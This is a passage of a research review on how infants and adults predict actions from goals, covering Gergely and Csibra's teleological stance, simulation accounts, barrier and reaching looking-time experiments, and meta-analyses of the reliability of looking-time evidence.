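# Predicting Actions from Goals: The Teleological Stance and Inverse Planning in Infants and Adults

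## Two accounts of how people predict what others will do

Action prediction is the ability to tell what someone will do next from what she is doing and where. Developmental psychologists look for its beginnings in infants who cannot yet talk. Researchers have offered two main accounts of how it works. In the first, the observer assumes that the other person has a goal, considers the obstacles, and expects the most efficient action that would achieve it. In the second, the observer simulates the other person's action with her own motor system, or the other person's choice with her own decision-making. A simpler alternative to both is that the observer has learned which movements usually follow which.

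Much of the debate concerns a short animation that Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues showed to infants in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). A small ball repeatedly approaches a barrier, jumps over it and comes to rest against a large ball on the other side. Then the barrier disappears, and the small ball could either jump as before or travel straight across. The jump would resemble what the observer has already seen, while the straight path would be new. An observer who still expects the straight path cannot have got that expectation by replaying the movement she watched, and the dispute is about where it came from.

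### Reasoning from goals

Two developmental psychologists, György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, developed the theory that grew out of this scene, and their *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) is its standard short statement. The theory has three elements. The action is what the agent does, here the jump. The goal is the state of the world that the action brings about, here contact between the balls. The constraints are the physical facts that limit what the agent can do, here a solid barrier in the way. The theory connects these elements through the efficiency principle, the assumption that an agent reaches its goal by the most efficient action the situation allows. Gergely and Csibra call this the principle of rational action, and other writers call it the rationality principle.

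Observers first use the principle to decide whether an action has a given goal at all. Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, hold that an end state explains an action if, and only if, the observer sees the action as the most justifiable way to reach that state within the constraints of reality. The jump counts as a means of reaching the large ball because the barrier blocks the direct route. If the barrier stood behind the small ball, out of its path, the same jump would end in the same place, but the ball could have taken a more direct route. The observer would then have no reason to treat contact as the goal, and according to the theory, she should have no particular expectation about the next approach.

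The principle also lets the observer fill in whatever she cannot see. Given any two of the three elements, she can infer the third, and Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, describes a scene for each case:

- From goal and constraints to action. The barrier has gone and the goal is the same, so the ball should go straight.
- From action and constraints to goal. A small ball slips through a gap in a wall. A large ball, too big for the gap, goes around the wall, and both leave the screen. The detour makes sense if the large ball is chasing the small one, so when the view widens the observer should expect it to catch up.
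- From action and goal to constraints. A ball jumps on its way to another ball, but a screen hides the ground beneath the jump. The jump is efficient only if there is something to clear, so the observer should infer an obstacle behind the screen.

None of these inferences would work without an assumption such as the efficiency principle. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call them inverse problems because the available information fits too many solutions. Someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Someone who wants coffee could get it in many ways, including by planting a coffee bush. Flat images of solid things are ambiguous in the same way. The visual system deals with this partly by assuming that light comes from above, which lets it interpret a shaded patch as a bulge or a dent. That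 assumption fails when the light comes from a lamp on the floor. The efficiency principle can also fail, but it is fairly safe because living things tend to save energy.

The most efficient path is not always the shortest, because effort counts as well as distance. A long way around may take less effort than squeezing through a narrow opening, and a sequence of few steps may take less than one of many. Even the simple rule that people take the shortest path involves a goal, since, as Csibra and Gergely point out in *Teleological understanding of actions*, an observer needs an end point in mind to call a path the shortest. An infant knows little about muscles and joints, but she could get by with rough substitutes for effort, such as the length of a path, the solidity of walls and the number of steps. An observer who relies on these substitutes might wrongly expect a person to make a movement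 that no human arm can make, if it looked like the quickest way to the object.

### With and without minds

The observer can do all this without considering what the ball thinks. She relates an action, a goal state and the physical constraints as she sees them. Gergely and Csibra call this the teleological stance, after the Greek word for an end. It differs from the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The two are easy to confuse. Gergely and colleagues used Dennett's term in the title of their 1995 paper, and Gergely and Csibra argued for the simpler, teleological interpretation only later.

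Csibra and Gergely illustrate the contrast with two answers to the riddle "Why did the chicken cross the road?" "To get to the other side" refers to a state of the world after the crossing, and it is a good answer if crossing was a sensible way to get there. "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a state of the chicken before the crossing that helped cause it. People also judge this answer by asking whether crossing made sense given that desire. Csibra and Gergely conclude that an explanation by desire contains a teleological one. The observer works out the end that would justify the action, then attributes to the agent a mental representation of that end.

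The two stances give different predictions when the agent is wrong about the world. Suppose the barrier is gone. An observer who considers only the world as it is will expect the small ball to take the straight path, while one who thinks the ball still believes the barrier is there will expect a jump. Pretense causes the same problem, since pouring from an empty jug achieves nothing in the real world. Csibra and Gergely propose that the child handles such cases by adding fictional states of affairs, attributing them to the agent as beliefs and desires, and applying the same principle to them. They compare this to how imaginary numbers let mathematicians take the square root of any real number. Gergely and Csibra make the strong claim that the principle itself does not change.

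When an agent's beliefs are true, as they usually are, the two stances lead to the same predictions. Evidence that infants expect efficient action therefore cannot show whether they ascribe mental states, and Csibra and Gergely accept this. They suspect that adults, too, mostly predict actions without considering mental states until they have reason to think an agent is mistaken about the facts.

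### Three things called simulation

The rival account goes by the name of simulation, a word that covers at least three different processes.

Motor simulation, or motor resonance, means predicting an observed action by activating one's own motor program for it. In *Action mirroring and action understanding*, Csibra describes the best-known version, the direct-matching hypothesis of Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues. On this hypothesis, when an observer watches a hand close on an apple, her visual system passes on the movement uninterpreted, and this activates the matching program in her own motor system. She knows what that program achieves when she runs it, so she knows the other person's goal. Csibra argues for the reverse order, which he calls action reconstruction. The observer first works out the goal by other means, and her motor system then uses it to rebuild the movement and keep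 track of what should come next. Both versions predict motor activity in someone who only watches, so finding such activity cannot decide between them, but its timing and how closely it matches the details of the movement might.

A separate literature, associated with the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, covers decision simulation. The observer runs the other person's situation through her own decision-making, without acting on the result, and predicts that he will do what she would do. She can also work backwards from his action, trying out different desires until she finds one that would have led her to do the same thing. She does not need a theory of people because she relies on the process that links her own goals to her own actions, but she has to assume that his abilities and preferences resemble hers.

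An observer who plans on another's behalf computes which action would best serve the agent's goal, without assuming that the agent computes it in the same way. A hiker who sees a goose set off for the far bank of a river expects it to fly straight over, though she would look for a bridge. She takes into account the goose's wings and its goal, but need not suppose that geese compare routes. An observer who takes the teleological stance plans on the agent's behalf in this way when she works out the most efficient action. Philosophers dispute whether this amounts to simulating the agent's reasoning.

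If the hiker simulated the goose's decision and corrected for every difference between herself and the goose, she would reach the same prediction as she would by planning. Decision simulation gives different predictions only to the extent that the observer fails to correct for some of her own traits. Csibra and Gergely grant that the two methods can hardly be told apart for members of one's own species, since imagining what one would do is a natural way to find the efficient action. That is why so many of the experiments use odd bodies, agents and movements.

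### Learned regularities, and where the accounts part

The third explanation is that observers learn links between actions and their effects through experience, without relying on efficiency or simulation. Seeing an action brings its effect to mind, and knowing the desired effect brings the action to mind. This is fast, and it often works because much of life is routine. Csibra and Gergely object that such links cannot adapt. An observer who has always seen people fill the coffee machine from the tap will still expect them to use the tap when the water is off, rather than the bottle of mineral water on the table. The links also don't identify which effect is the goal. For example, someone running toward a bus stop is not trying to sweat, even though running reliably makes people sweat.

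Csibra treats the explanations as different ways to estimate how likely an agent with a given goal is to act in a given way. An observer can rely on how often the goal and the action have occurred together, on what her own motor system produces when she gives it the goal, or on how efficiently the action achieves the goal. The table shows what an observer should expect if she used only one of these methods. Planning on another's behalf is in the same column as the teleological stance.

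| Test case | Teleological stance | Motor simulation | Decision simulation | Learned regularities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action the observer cannot perform | That action, if it is the agent's cheapest way to the goal | Nothing, or the nearest movement she can make herself | What she would do with her own abilities | That action, but only if she has often seen it |
| An unfamiliar agent, such as a geometric shape | The cheapest path, as for a person | Nothing, since she has no matching body part | Nothing, unless she takes the shape to be like herself | Nothing at first, then a repeat of what the shape has done |
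| A changed constraint (the barrier goes) | The newly available straight path | The straight path if she starts from the goal; nothing before the movement starts if she only matches movements | The straight path | Another jump, unless wider experience outweighs it |
| A familiar but inefficient habit | The efficient action, so she is wrong | The habit, if it is also her own | The habit, if it is also her own | The habit |

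Changing the constraint is a less clean test than it seems. An observer who predicts by simulating decisions also expects the straight path if she is willing to put herself in the ball's place. An observer who has learned only regularities might expect it too, if she has learned that things with a clear way ahead tend to move straight toward what they approach. Nobody has a full list of the regularities a twelve-month-old has had occasion to learn, so it is hard to say what an infant relying on them should expect. The barrier scene is therefore most informative when the agent is too strange to simulate and the study includes a control, such as a barrier that stands out of the way, in which the movements are the same and only their efficiency differs.

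Habits are hard to predict by reasoning from goals. Suppose a man walks home by the long street every evening, although the city has opened a footpath that would save him ten minutes. An observer who trusts the efficiency principle will expect him to take the footpath. Schachner and Carey (2013) argue that inefficient action counts as evidence against the goal an observer has ascribed. They add that people all over the world watch dance and ritual, where the movements often serve no visible end. Gergely mentions two ways the observer can keep the principle. She can credit the man with a standing disposition to act this way, or she can suppose that some condition she has overlooked makes the action sensible. Either explanation may be correct, but if she can always use one of them, no action will count against the principle. A fair test therefore has to fix the goal and the constraints in advance.

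People need not use only one method. Csibra and Gergely think the three methods complement each other, with learned links supplying a quick first guess that simulation or efficiency reasoning then checks. Efficiency reasoning applies to the widest range of agents and actions, but it is slow, which is a disadvantage when following a movement as it happens. Evidence that people use one method in one task doesn't rule out their using the others in other tasks.

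A machine trained to predict people from records of their past behavior could work in similar ways. It could rely on regularities in those records, work out the efficient action from a representation of goals and constraints, or repeat the person's own decision process. All three methods may do equally well in familiar situations and differ only when something changes, such as the removal of a barrier. Gergely raised this issue with roboticists in 2003, when robots that imitated people copied visible movements without understanding their purpose. He also recalled arguing with AI researchers who claimed that their neural-network simulations could account for his infant findings without any notion of goal or efficiency. If those researchers were right, correct predictions alone would not show how a machine or a child predicts actions. The report begins with infants' looking times and doubts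 about their reliability, followed by anticipatory eye movements, animal studies, motor training and brain measures. Later sections cover Bayesian models of adult judgment and their rivals, neural networks trained on behavior, and whether predicting from goals requires repeating the agent's reasoning.

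## Looking-time experiments on infants' expectation of efficient action

Twelve-month-olds cannot say where they expect a ball to go, so researchers time how long they look at its movements. Infants lose interest in an event they have seen many times, and their interest returns when something changes. Experimenters therefore habituate the infant, repeating one event until looking time falls to a set level, and then compare how long the infant looks at each of two test events. Infants also tend to look longer at events they find unexpected or hard to process. Psychologists call methods that rely on this tendency "violation of expectation" methods.

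### The barrier experiment

Gergely and colleagues designed their 1995 experiment so that boredom with the familiar and surprise at the unexpected would make infants look longer at different test events. Wik (2021) describes the animation in *Teleological Stance*, a student thesis that reviews the field. A large ball swells and shrinks back, and a small ball does the same. The small ball moves toward the large one, stops at an upright rectangle between them and returns to where it started. Then it sets off again, jumps over the rectangle and continues until it touches the large ball, and both swell and shrink once more. Adults who watched this talked about the balls as if they had minds. A viewer might think, for instance, that the small ball hesitates and the large one urges it on.

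Twelve-month-olds in a control group watched the same movements, but the rectangle stood behind the small ball, so the ball jumped with nothing in its way. After habituation, the experimenters removed the rectangle for both groups. The infants then saw the small ball either make the same jump or go straight to the large ball.

The infants who had seen the ball clear a real obstacle looked longer at the old jump. Boredom with the familiar movement would have produced the opposite result. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the jump surprised the infants because it had become inefficient once the rectangle was gone. In their review of this and later studies, Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) likewise interpret the result as evidence that infants attribute to the agent the goal of reaching the target and expect it to get there efficiently.

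The control group looked about equally long at the two events. These infants saw the same jump as the first group, so the first group's result cannot be due to a jump being livelier to watch than a straight roll. The theory also predicts no preference here, since a jump over nothing gives the infants no goal to predict from, but the lack of a preference is weak evidence for the theory. Wik points out that the groups were small, and a small group can easily fail to show a real preference.

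Two early critics, Premack and Premack, suggested that infants merely expect an "appropriate" change of means when circumstances change. Gergely and Csibra replied in 1997 that this was a less precise version of their own account. The reply seems fair, since judging which change is appropriate requires some standard, and efficiency is the obvious one. Explanations that don't involve efficiency challenge the account more seriously, and later experimenters designed their experiments to address them.

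### Agents without faces, and scenes with a part missing

The small ball in the 1995 animation sets off by itself, turns back and seems to exchange signals with the large ball, much as an animal would. Infants might have recognized it as a living thing and applied what they already knew about how living things move. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) ran three experiments to test this in *Goal attribution without agency cues*. In the first, nine-month-olds responded as the twelve-month-olds had, but six-month-olds did not. The researchers then removed the signs of life. A small ball flew over the rectangle to the large one, and nothing in the scene showed whether it moved by itself or someone had thrown it. In the control version, the ball had enough room to pass under the rectangle, so the high flight was unnecessary.

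Infants who had seen the rectangle block the way still looked longer at the curved path once the rectangle was gone, and infants in the control group again showed no preference. A third experiment ruled out the possibility that infants had transferred agent-like properties from one object to another. Csibra and colleagues concluded that infants treat anything as pursuing a goal if its movements fit the principle, without first deciding whether it is an agent.

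It was harder to explain why six-month-olds had failed. Wik describes a 2005 study in which Kamewari and colleagues tested infants of six and a half months with a human, a humanoid robot and a moving box. The infants expected efficient action from the human and the robot but not from the box, which suggested that young infants reserve such expectations for people and things that look like people. In 2008 Csibra tested infants of the same age with a box that went around the obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and they did treat it as having a goal. Csibra considered variability the most important behavioral cue that something is pursuing a goal, since an object that always takes the same path could be on rails. Wik notes that infants had expected efficient action from Kamewari's robot even though its route did not vary, so a human-like body may also signal a goal to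 young infants.

These results count against the direct-matching form of motor simulation. Infants of six and a half months cannot walk around an obstacle, twelve-month-olds cannot jump over one, and the box and the ball have no limbs for infants to match to their own. Yet infants of both ages respond to how efficient the actions they watch are. The results do not rule out decision simulation, or motor simulation that starts from the goal.

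Other experiments tested whether infants can infer a part of a scene that they cannot see. Csibra, Bíró and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, used two of the scenes that Gergely describes, the chase and the jump behind a screen. When the researchers removed the screen, twelve-month-olds looked longer if there was no obstacle behind it, which suggests that they had inferred one to explain the jump. In the chase experiment, the infants saw the pursuit but not how it ended, and twelve-month-olds expected it to end in contact.

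Nine-month-olds showed neither pattern, although infants of that age pass the original barrier test. In the barrier test, infants see the action, the goal and the obstacle together and only have to update the action they expect when the obstacle is removed, whereas in the 2003 scenes they had to infer an obstacle or an ending they had never seen. Csibra and colleagues suggested that younger infants may not yet be able to form such hypotheses. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, repeated the chase experiment with modifications and additional controls and also found that twelve-month-olds could work out the event's goal, at least under some circumstances.

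Brandone and Wellman's 2009 study, which Wik reviews, habituated infants of eight, ten and twelve months to a person reaching over a barrier for a ball. Some infants saw the person grasp the ball and others saw the reach fall short. Once the barrier was gone, the ten- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the roundabout reach than at a direct one, whether or not they had seen the person succeed. The eight-month-olds did so only if they had seen the person grasp the ball. Infants who see only failed reaches have to infer the end state, and they become able to do this in the same few months that they start to succeed with the hidden obstacle.

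### Cost as a matter of degree

An infant can pass the barrier test without any idea of cost. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, list three simpler explanations that fit the earlier results. Infants might know that solid things cannot pass through each other and also follow a rule that agents take a straight path when nothing is in the way. They might start with no expectation, learn during habituation that this particular agent acts efficiently, and assume it will continue to do so. Or they might learn a visual pattern, that the agent jumps just high enough to clear the barrier. The usual control group cannot rule out the last two explanations, because its infants see an agent that never acts efficiently and whose jumps bear no relation to the barrier, so they cannot learn either the agent's efficiency or the visual pattern.

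Liu and Spelke therefore replaced the choice between a jump and a straight path with a choice between two jumps. In their animations, a red sphere with eyes and a smile set off toward a blue cone. A gray barrier fell in its way with a thud, and the sphere backed off, came forward again and jumped over it. During habituation the barriers were 3, 5 or 6 units high, and the sphere cleared them by the same margin each time, with jumps of 6.5, 8.5 or 9.5 units. In the test the barrier was only 1 unit high, and the sphere cleared it with either a new, low jump of 4.5 units or the familiar high jump of 9.5. Both paths were curved, so an infant who expected only that agents take straight paths would have no reason to be more surprised by one than by the other.

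Each of the three experiments tested 20 infants, all about six months old. Habituation lasted six to twelve trials and ended when an infant's total looking time over three consecutive trials fell below half the total for the first three. In the test, the infant saw each jump three times, in alternation, and a trial ended when the infant had looked away for two seconds or had looked for a total of one minute. Caregivers kept their eyes closed, and the people timing the infants' looking did not know which jump was on the screen. The experiments differed only in where the barrier fell.

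| Experiment | Barrier during habituation | Barrier at test | Mean looking, high jump | Mean looking, low jump | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the agent's way | Low, in the agent's way | 16.24 s | 11.35 s | d = 0.70, p = .006 |
| 2 | Beyond the goal | Low, beyond the goal | 11.21 s | 12.76 s | d = 0.10, p = .646 |
| 3 | Beyond the goal | Low, in the agent's way | 12.54 s | 10.20 s | d = 0.63, p = .011 |

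In Liu and Spelke's Experiment 1, infants looked longer at the high jump, which was familiar but wasteful. Every jump lasted 0.9 seconds, so higher jumps were also faster, and infants may simply like fast movement. Experiment 2 tested this by showing the same jumps with all barriers beyond the goal, where they blocked nothing, and the preference disappeared. The direct comparison between the two experiments is less secure than the separate results. It gave p = .042, which rose to .081 when Liu and Spelke left out one infant with an unusually strong influence on the result. They describe the two analyses as equivalent, although only the first is below the conventional threshold of .05.

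Experiment 3 is the most informative of the three. The infants first watched the sphere jump repeatedly with no barrier in its path, as in Experiment 2, and then saw a barrier fall in its way for the first time. They had seen no evidence that this agent was ever efficient, and they could not have learned that its jumps matched the height of the barrier. They still looked longer at the high jump. Liu and Spelke infer that infants have an "overhypothesis", a general assumption about all kinds of agents that they apply to each new one.

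This finding complicates Gergely and Csibra's theory, which predicts that infants who have seen pointless jumps will have no particular expectation when the barrier falls. Liu and Spelke suggest that inefficient action makes infants suspend their expectation of efficiency only for the situation in which they saw it, so a new obstacle revives the expectation. Wik considers the possibility that infants found even the high jump tolerably efficient, and that they stop expecting efficiency from an agent only when its behavior makes no sense at all. Wik also proposes that infants become biased against expecting efficiency without abandoning the expectation, and that a conspicuous change such as a falling barrier is enough to restore it. All of these proposals keep the efficiency principle, but they make it harder to predict when an infant will apply it.

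The three experiments rule out learning in the laboratory, but not learning at home during the infants' first six months. Liu and Spelke also acknowledge that infants might have compared the length or indirectness of the paths without considering effort. Testing for effort would require keeping the path the same and varying the force or planning it takes. *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) studied three-month-olds, and its findings belong with the evidence on motor training.

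### Which goal, and how much it is worth

In the barrier scenes, the infant has to work out the agent's path to a single goal, but in many everyday predictions the observer knows the possible paths and has to work out what the person wants. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward devised what became the standard test of this in infants. Someone sits in front of two toys placed side by side and repeatedly reaches for the same one. The experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. In one test event the person reaches along a new path for the same toy, and in the other she reaches along the old path for the other toy.

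In Woodward's experiment, infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person reached for the new toy, even though they had already seen that movement. As in the barrier experiment, this shows that they had not merely memorized the movement. But the efficiency principle does not predict which toy the person will reach for, since both reaches take the same effort, so the infants had to rely on what they had seen her choose. They may have attributed a goal to her, or they may only have linked a hand with a toy and noticed when the pair changed. Such a link is a learned regularity, as described earlier, so Woodward's result separates the accounts less well than the barrier experiment does. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo and colleagues (2023) found that three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach, do not start out expecting a reach to be for an object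 rather than a place, but quickly learn which it is from watching a particular person.

Observers can infer how much someone wants a thing from the effort they will make to get it. A man who climbs a steep hill to visit one café and won't cross the road for another probably prefers the first. Liu and Spelke ended their 2017 paper by asking whether infants could infer desires from effort in this way. Liu, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Spelke took up the question the same year in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. Infants saw an agent reach two goals equally often, but the agent was willing to do more to reach one of them. When the agent could then choose freely between the two, the ten-month-olds expected it to choose the goal it had worked harder for. The result held for barriers of different heights, gaps of different widths and ramps of different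 steepness.

The agent had reached each goal equally often, so an infant who only counted how often it did so would have had no basis for predicting a preference. A single visual feature, such as height, could not account for the results in all three versions. The infants seem to have put the different obstacles on a common scale of effort, or at least of difficulty, and inferred how much the agent valued each goal from what it would do to reach it. Bayesian models of adult judgment make the same inference with explicit probabilities.

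### Scenes with more than one agent

If infants expect each agent to save effort, they might also expect two agents who work together to minimize their combined effort. Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, tested this with 32 fourteen-month-old infants. In six animated scenes, a yellow cone picked up a small ball and pushed it through a gap in a wall to a red shape, which put it on a stack. Sometimes the cone and sometimes the red shape had to detour around barriers of various lengths.

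At test, each infant saw two scenes in which the agents followed the same path, and the experimenters changed only the surroundings by removing one barrier or another. For 16 infants, the removal made one agent's detour unnecessary in one of the scenes. For the other 16, each agent took the shortest route available for its own part of the task, but in one scene the pair could have passed the ball along another route with a shorter total path. These infants looked longer at that scene than at the one in which no shorter route existed (p = .006, d = 0.79). A preference for certain movements cannot explain the difference, because the movements were identical. Infants who judged each agent separately would have had no reason to look longer, since each agent's own route was efficient.

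Mascaro and Csibra suspect that infants treat the pair much like a single body with two parts, and add up the path lengths as they would for a person who uses first one hand and then the other. If so, the infants need not suppose that either agent cares about the other's effort. Mascaro and Csibra also tested younger infants, with inconclusive results.

A helper's goal is to make another agent's goal easier to reach. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) asked whether twelve-month-olds understand helping this way. In the animations, a yellow circle wanted a strawberry behind a wall. Alone, it had to take a long way around, but when a green square was present, the square cleared an obstacle from a gap in the wall and the circle took the shorter path. Three groups of 24 infants each saw eight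 such scenes, followed by a pair of test events that differed between groups.

In the first group's test events, the square opened either a door that gave the circle a short path or, with the same effort, a door that gave it a longer one. The infants looked for 20.75 seconds on average when it opened the less useful door and 17.78 seconds when it opened the better one. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was 0.54. A value of 1 favors neither, so this result is close to uninformative. In the second group's test events, the square moved either the obstacle in the circle's way or one that blocked nothing. The infants looked almost equally long at the two events (16.35 and 15.92 seconds), and the Bayes factor of 0.11 means that the data were about nine times as likely if there was no difference.

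The third group saw the square help in both test events, while the circle either went straight to the strawberry or made a needless detour. These infants looked for 17.32 seconds at the detour and 10.02 seconds at the direct path, with a Bayes factor of about 324. The animations therefore elicited an expectation that the circle would move efficiently, but infants showed no sign of expecting the square to make the circle's path less effortful.

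The contrast with the fourteen-month-olds may come from the two-month difference in age, but the tasks also differ. Mascaro and Csibra's infants could add up the efforts of two agents who handed over one ball, while Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues' infants had to understand that one agent's goal was to reduce another's effort. The infants may also have thought that the square simply liked moving obstacles, which would give them no reason to expect it to prefer an obstacle whose removal was useful. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues call their infant results somewhat inconclusive, and they went on to test three-year-olds. These children identified the helper as the agent who had reduced the other's effort, but when asked to help, they did not choose the obstacle whose removal would save the most effort.

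### Surprise after the fact

All of these results are differences in how long infants look at something that has already happened or is happening in front of them. Mascaro and Csibra began timing when the agents had finished and the image had frozen. Liu and Spelke timed each trial from its beginning, but their animation lasted five seconds and then repeated, so an infant who looked for 10 to 16 seconds saw the jump about two or three times and did most of her looking after she knew what the sphere would do.

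An infant could therefore produce these results either by predicting the straight path before the ball moves and being surprised when it jumps, or by predicting nothing and failing to find a reason for the jump after seeing it. Adults often react in the second way. Someone who sees a neighbor leave his house through a window will stare, even if she hadn't been predicting that he would use the door. The efficiency principle can tell an observer both which action to expect and whether an action she has just seen makes sense. Mascaro and Csibra describe the assumption of rationality mainly as a way to assess guesses about goals, which is closer to judging an action after seeing it.

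The comparison is also relative. Infants who look longer at a jump than at a straight path may have expected the straight path, or they may have expected neither and found the straight path less odd. Experiments that compare only two outcomes cannot distinguish these possibilities. If a scene allows one wasteful action and several efficient ones, infants who predict a specific path should be surprised by every other path, while infants who judge an action only after seeing it should accept any efficient path. A box that goes left on some trials and right on others comes close to such a test, and six-month-olds seem to accept both routes.

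The looking-time findings remain relevant to how infants understand action if the differences in looking time hold up when researchers pool small studies and allow for unpublished ones. But testing whether infants predict efficient action requires a measure taken before the action ends, such as an eye movement to where the ball is about to go.

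## How reliable the looking-time evidence is

Infants tire quickly and are hard to recruit, so most experiments on their expectations are small, often with 16 to 24 infants in a group. In groups of this size, a few infants who happen to stare at one event can create or hide a difference in average looking time. Critics also question whether longer looking at an "unexpected" event shows that it broke an expectation. Infants look longer at things that are new, bright or moving, so they may be reacting to the event's appearance.

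Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested both objections by pooling earlier studies. They screened 2,798 records and kept 33 papers, five of them unpublished, with 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Some studies concerned solid objects, such as a ball that rolls off a platform and hovers in the air. Most concerned agents, including the one with Liu and Spelke's jumping sphere. The timing of infants' looks seems fairly dependable, since a second person checked it in 93% of the studies, and in at least 74% the person doing the timing did not know the order of the test events.

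### Surprise and visual novelty in the same infants

Kunin and colleagues expressed each result as a standardized effect size (d or SMD) so that they could compare studies with different scenes. The effect size is the difference between two average looking times divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

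They calculated two effects from three consecutive trials: the last habituation trial, the first expected test event and the first unexpected one. In the barrier scene, the surprise effect is how much longer infants look at the old jump, which is now inefficient, than at the new efficient path. The visual novelty effect is how much longer they look at that efficient path, which is new to them but expected, than at the last jump they saw during habituation.

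| | Surprise | Visual novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra looking | 2.13 s | 1.70 s |
| Effect size (95% confidence interval) | 0.290 (0.208 to 0.372) | 0.239 (0.109 to 0.369) |
| Studies with an effect above zero | 62 of 76 | 49 of 76 |
| Larger when infants habituated fully | No | Yes |
| Changed with age | Smaller in older infants | No reliable change |

The effect of surprise on looking time is small, but about as large as the response to visual novelty, which few researchers dispute. The difference was not statistically significant, and the Bayes factor of 0.19 means that the data were about five times as likely if the two effects were the same size as if they differed.

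Pooling cannot correct for studies that nobody published. If journals prefer positive results, small studies will be published mainly when they happen to find large effects. Kunin and colleagues checked for this bias in two ways. For surprise, Egger's test showed that less precise studies reported larger effects (p < .001), but a selection model gave no evidence that significant results were overrepresented (p = .317). Neither test showed bias for visual novelty, which makes sense because a paper's publication did not depend on it.

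The researchers then estimated the size of the surprise effect after correcting for publication bias. The trim-and-fill method, which adds hypothetical missing studies until small studies no longer tend to show large effects, reduced the estimate to 0.166 (confidence interval 0.075 to 0.257). The selection model gave 0.228 (0.100 to 0.357). Both intervals are above zero, so publication bias probably inflated the effect but did not create it.

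Kunin and colleagues assessed 201 papers in full but excluded 106 because the necessary data were unavailable. They mention that some of the excluded papers reported the opposite pattern, longer looking at the expected or familiar event. The share of studies with an effect above zero might have been lower if their data had been available.

### Could novelty explain the surprise?

Novelty and surprise effects of similar size could both reflect the same response. Kunin and colleagues reasoned that if infants react only to visual change, whatever makes one effect larger should also make the other larger. But the novelty effect was larger in studies that used habituation than in studies that showed a fixed number of trials, while the surprise effect was not. Similarly, infants who lost interest faster responded more strongly to the visually new event, but no more strongly to the unexpected one.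 Kunin and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that the two responses are separate.

Part of that contrast may come from how the two effects are calculated. The calculation of visual novelty includes the last habituation trial, but the calculation of surprise does not. Infants who habituate have short looks at the end of habituation by definition, so a longer look on the next trial is likely even if they notice nothing in particular. This would enlarge the novelty effect without changing the surprise effect. The different predictors are therefore weaker evidence of two mental processes than they first appear.

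The design of the barrier experiment is better evidence, because a preference for novelty would make infants look longer at the efficient path. Across the pooled studies, the surprise effect was about the same size whether the expected event was more novel than the unexpected one or equally novel (p = .513). A preference for novelty therefore cannot account for the results, and it may have made the surprise effect look smaller than it is.

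A preference for familiar things could account for the looking-time results. Some researchers think that infants prefer to keep looking at a scene until they have taken it in, and only then turn to something new. Infants in the barrier experiment might then look longer at the old jump because they were still taking it in. Psychologists still dispute whether infants shift from the familiar to the new in this way, and a large collaborative project, ManyBabies 5, set out to test it. The control groups are the best available check, since infants in those groups should also look longer at the jump if this explanation is right.

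### Studies of efficiency alone

Wik separately pooled the experimental and control conditions from 15 papers on efficient action, published between 1995 and 2019. The papers include 36 experimental conditions with 737 infants and 17 control conditions with 283 infants. Infants in the experimental conditions looked longer at the inefficient test event, with an average effect of d = 0.43. The average effect in the control conditions was d = −0.074, which is not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two averages was significant (p < .001).

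A general preference for the familiar jump would have produced a positive effect in the control conditions too. If earlier control groups had merely been too small to show a preference for the new, straight path, Wik expected the larger pooled sample to reveal one, but it did not. Wik's result therefore supports Gergely and Csibra's claim that infants form no particular expectation about an agent whose behavior made no sense, although Liu and Spelke's third experiment is an exception.

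The figure of 0.43 is probably too high. Wik included only published papers and did not calculate a corrected estimate, although Egger's test gave strong signs of bias (p < .001). The study with the largest effect had 14 infants. The effects also varied much more between studies than chance would explain, so 0.43 is an average over experiments whose true effects may have been quite different. Wik deliberately included some conditions, such as failed reaches, in which the original researchers expected infants to have trouble seeing a goal.

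Kunin and colleagues found no reliable difference in the surprise effect between studies of agents and studies of objects (p = .361), but they do not give a separate effect size for studies of agents in their main results. In many of their agent studies, infants only had to notice which toy someone preferred, so these results do not replace Wik's narrower estimate.

The two analyses seem to disagree about age. Wik found larger effects in older infants: 0.19 at three and a half months, 0.57 at six to seven months, 0.32 at eight to ten months and 0.83 at twelve to fourteen months. Kunin and colleagues found that the surprise effect shrank with age. Most of the disagreement comes from the oldest infants. When Wik left out the oldest group, effect size was no longer reliably related to age (r = .119, p = .562), and two unusually large effects may have raised that group's average. Kunin and colleagues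 included no infants older than 12 months, and their list of papers does not include the 1995 barrier experiment or Csibra's follow-ups of 1999 and 2003.

In both analyses, infants of different ages also come from different experiments. Kunin and colleagues point out that researchers may give younger infants simpler scenes, which would make their effects look larger. To learn whether the expectation of efficiency grows stronger, researchers would have to show the same scenes to infants across a wide range of ages, or follow the same infants over time. The effect at three and a half months was not significant in Wik's analysis. Liu and Almeida have pooled the studies of infants between two and four months, which bear on whether infants need experience of reaching.

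### How many infants a study needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional threshold of p < .05. When each infant sees both test events, this requires roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or 7.85 / d², infants, where d is the average difference between an infant's two looking times divided by the standard deviation of those differences. An effect of 0.29 requires about 93 infants.

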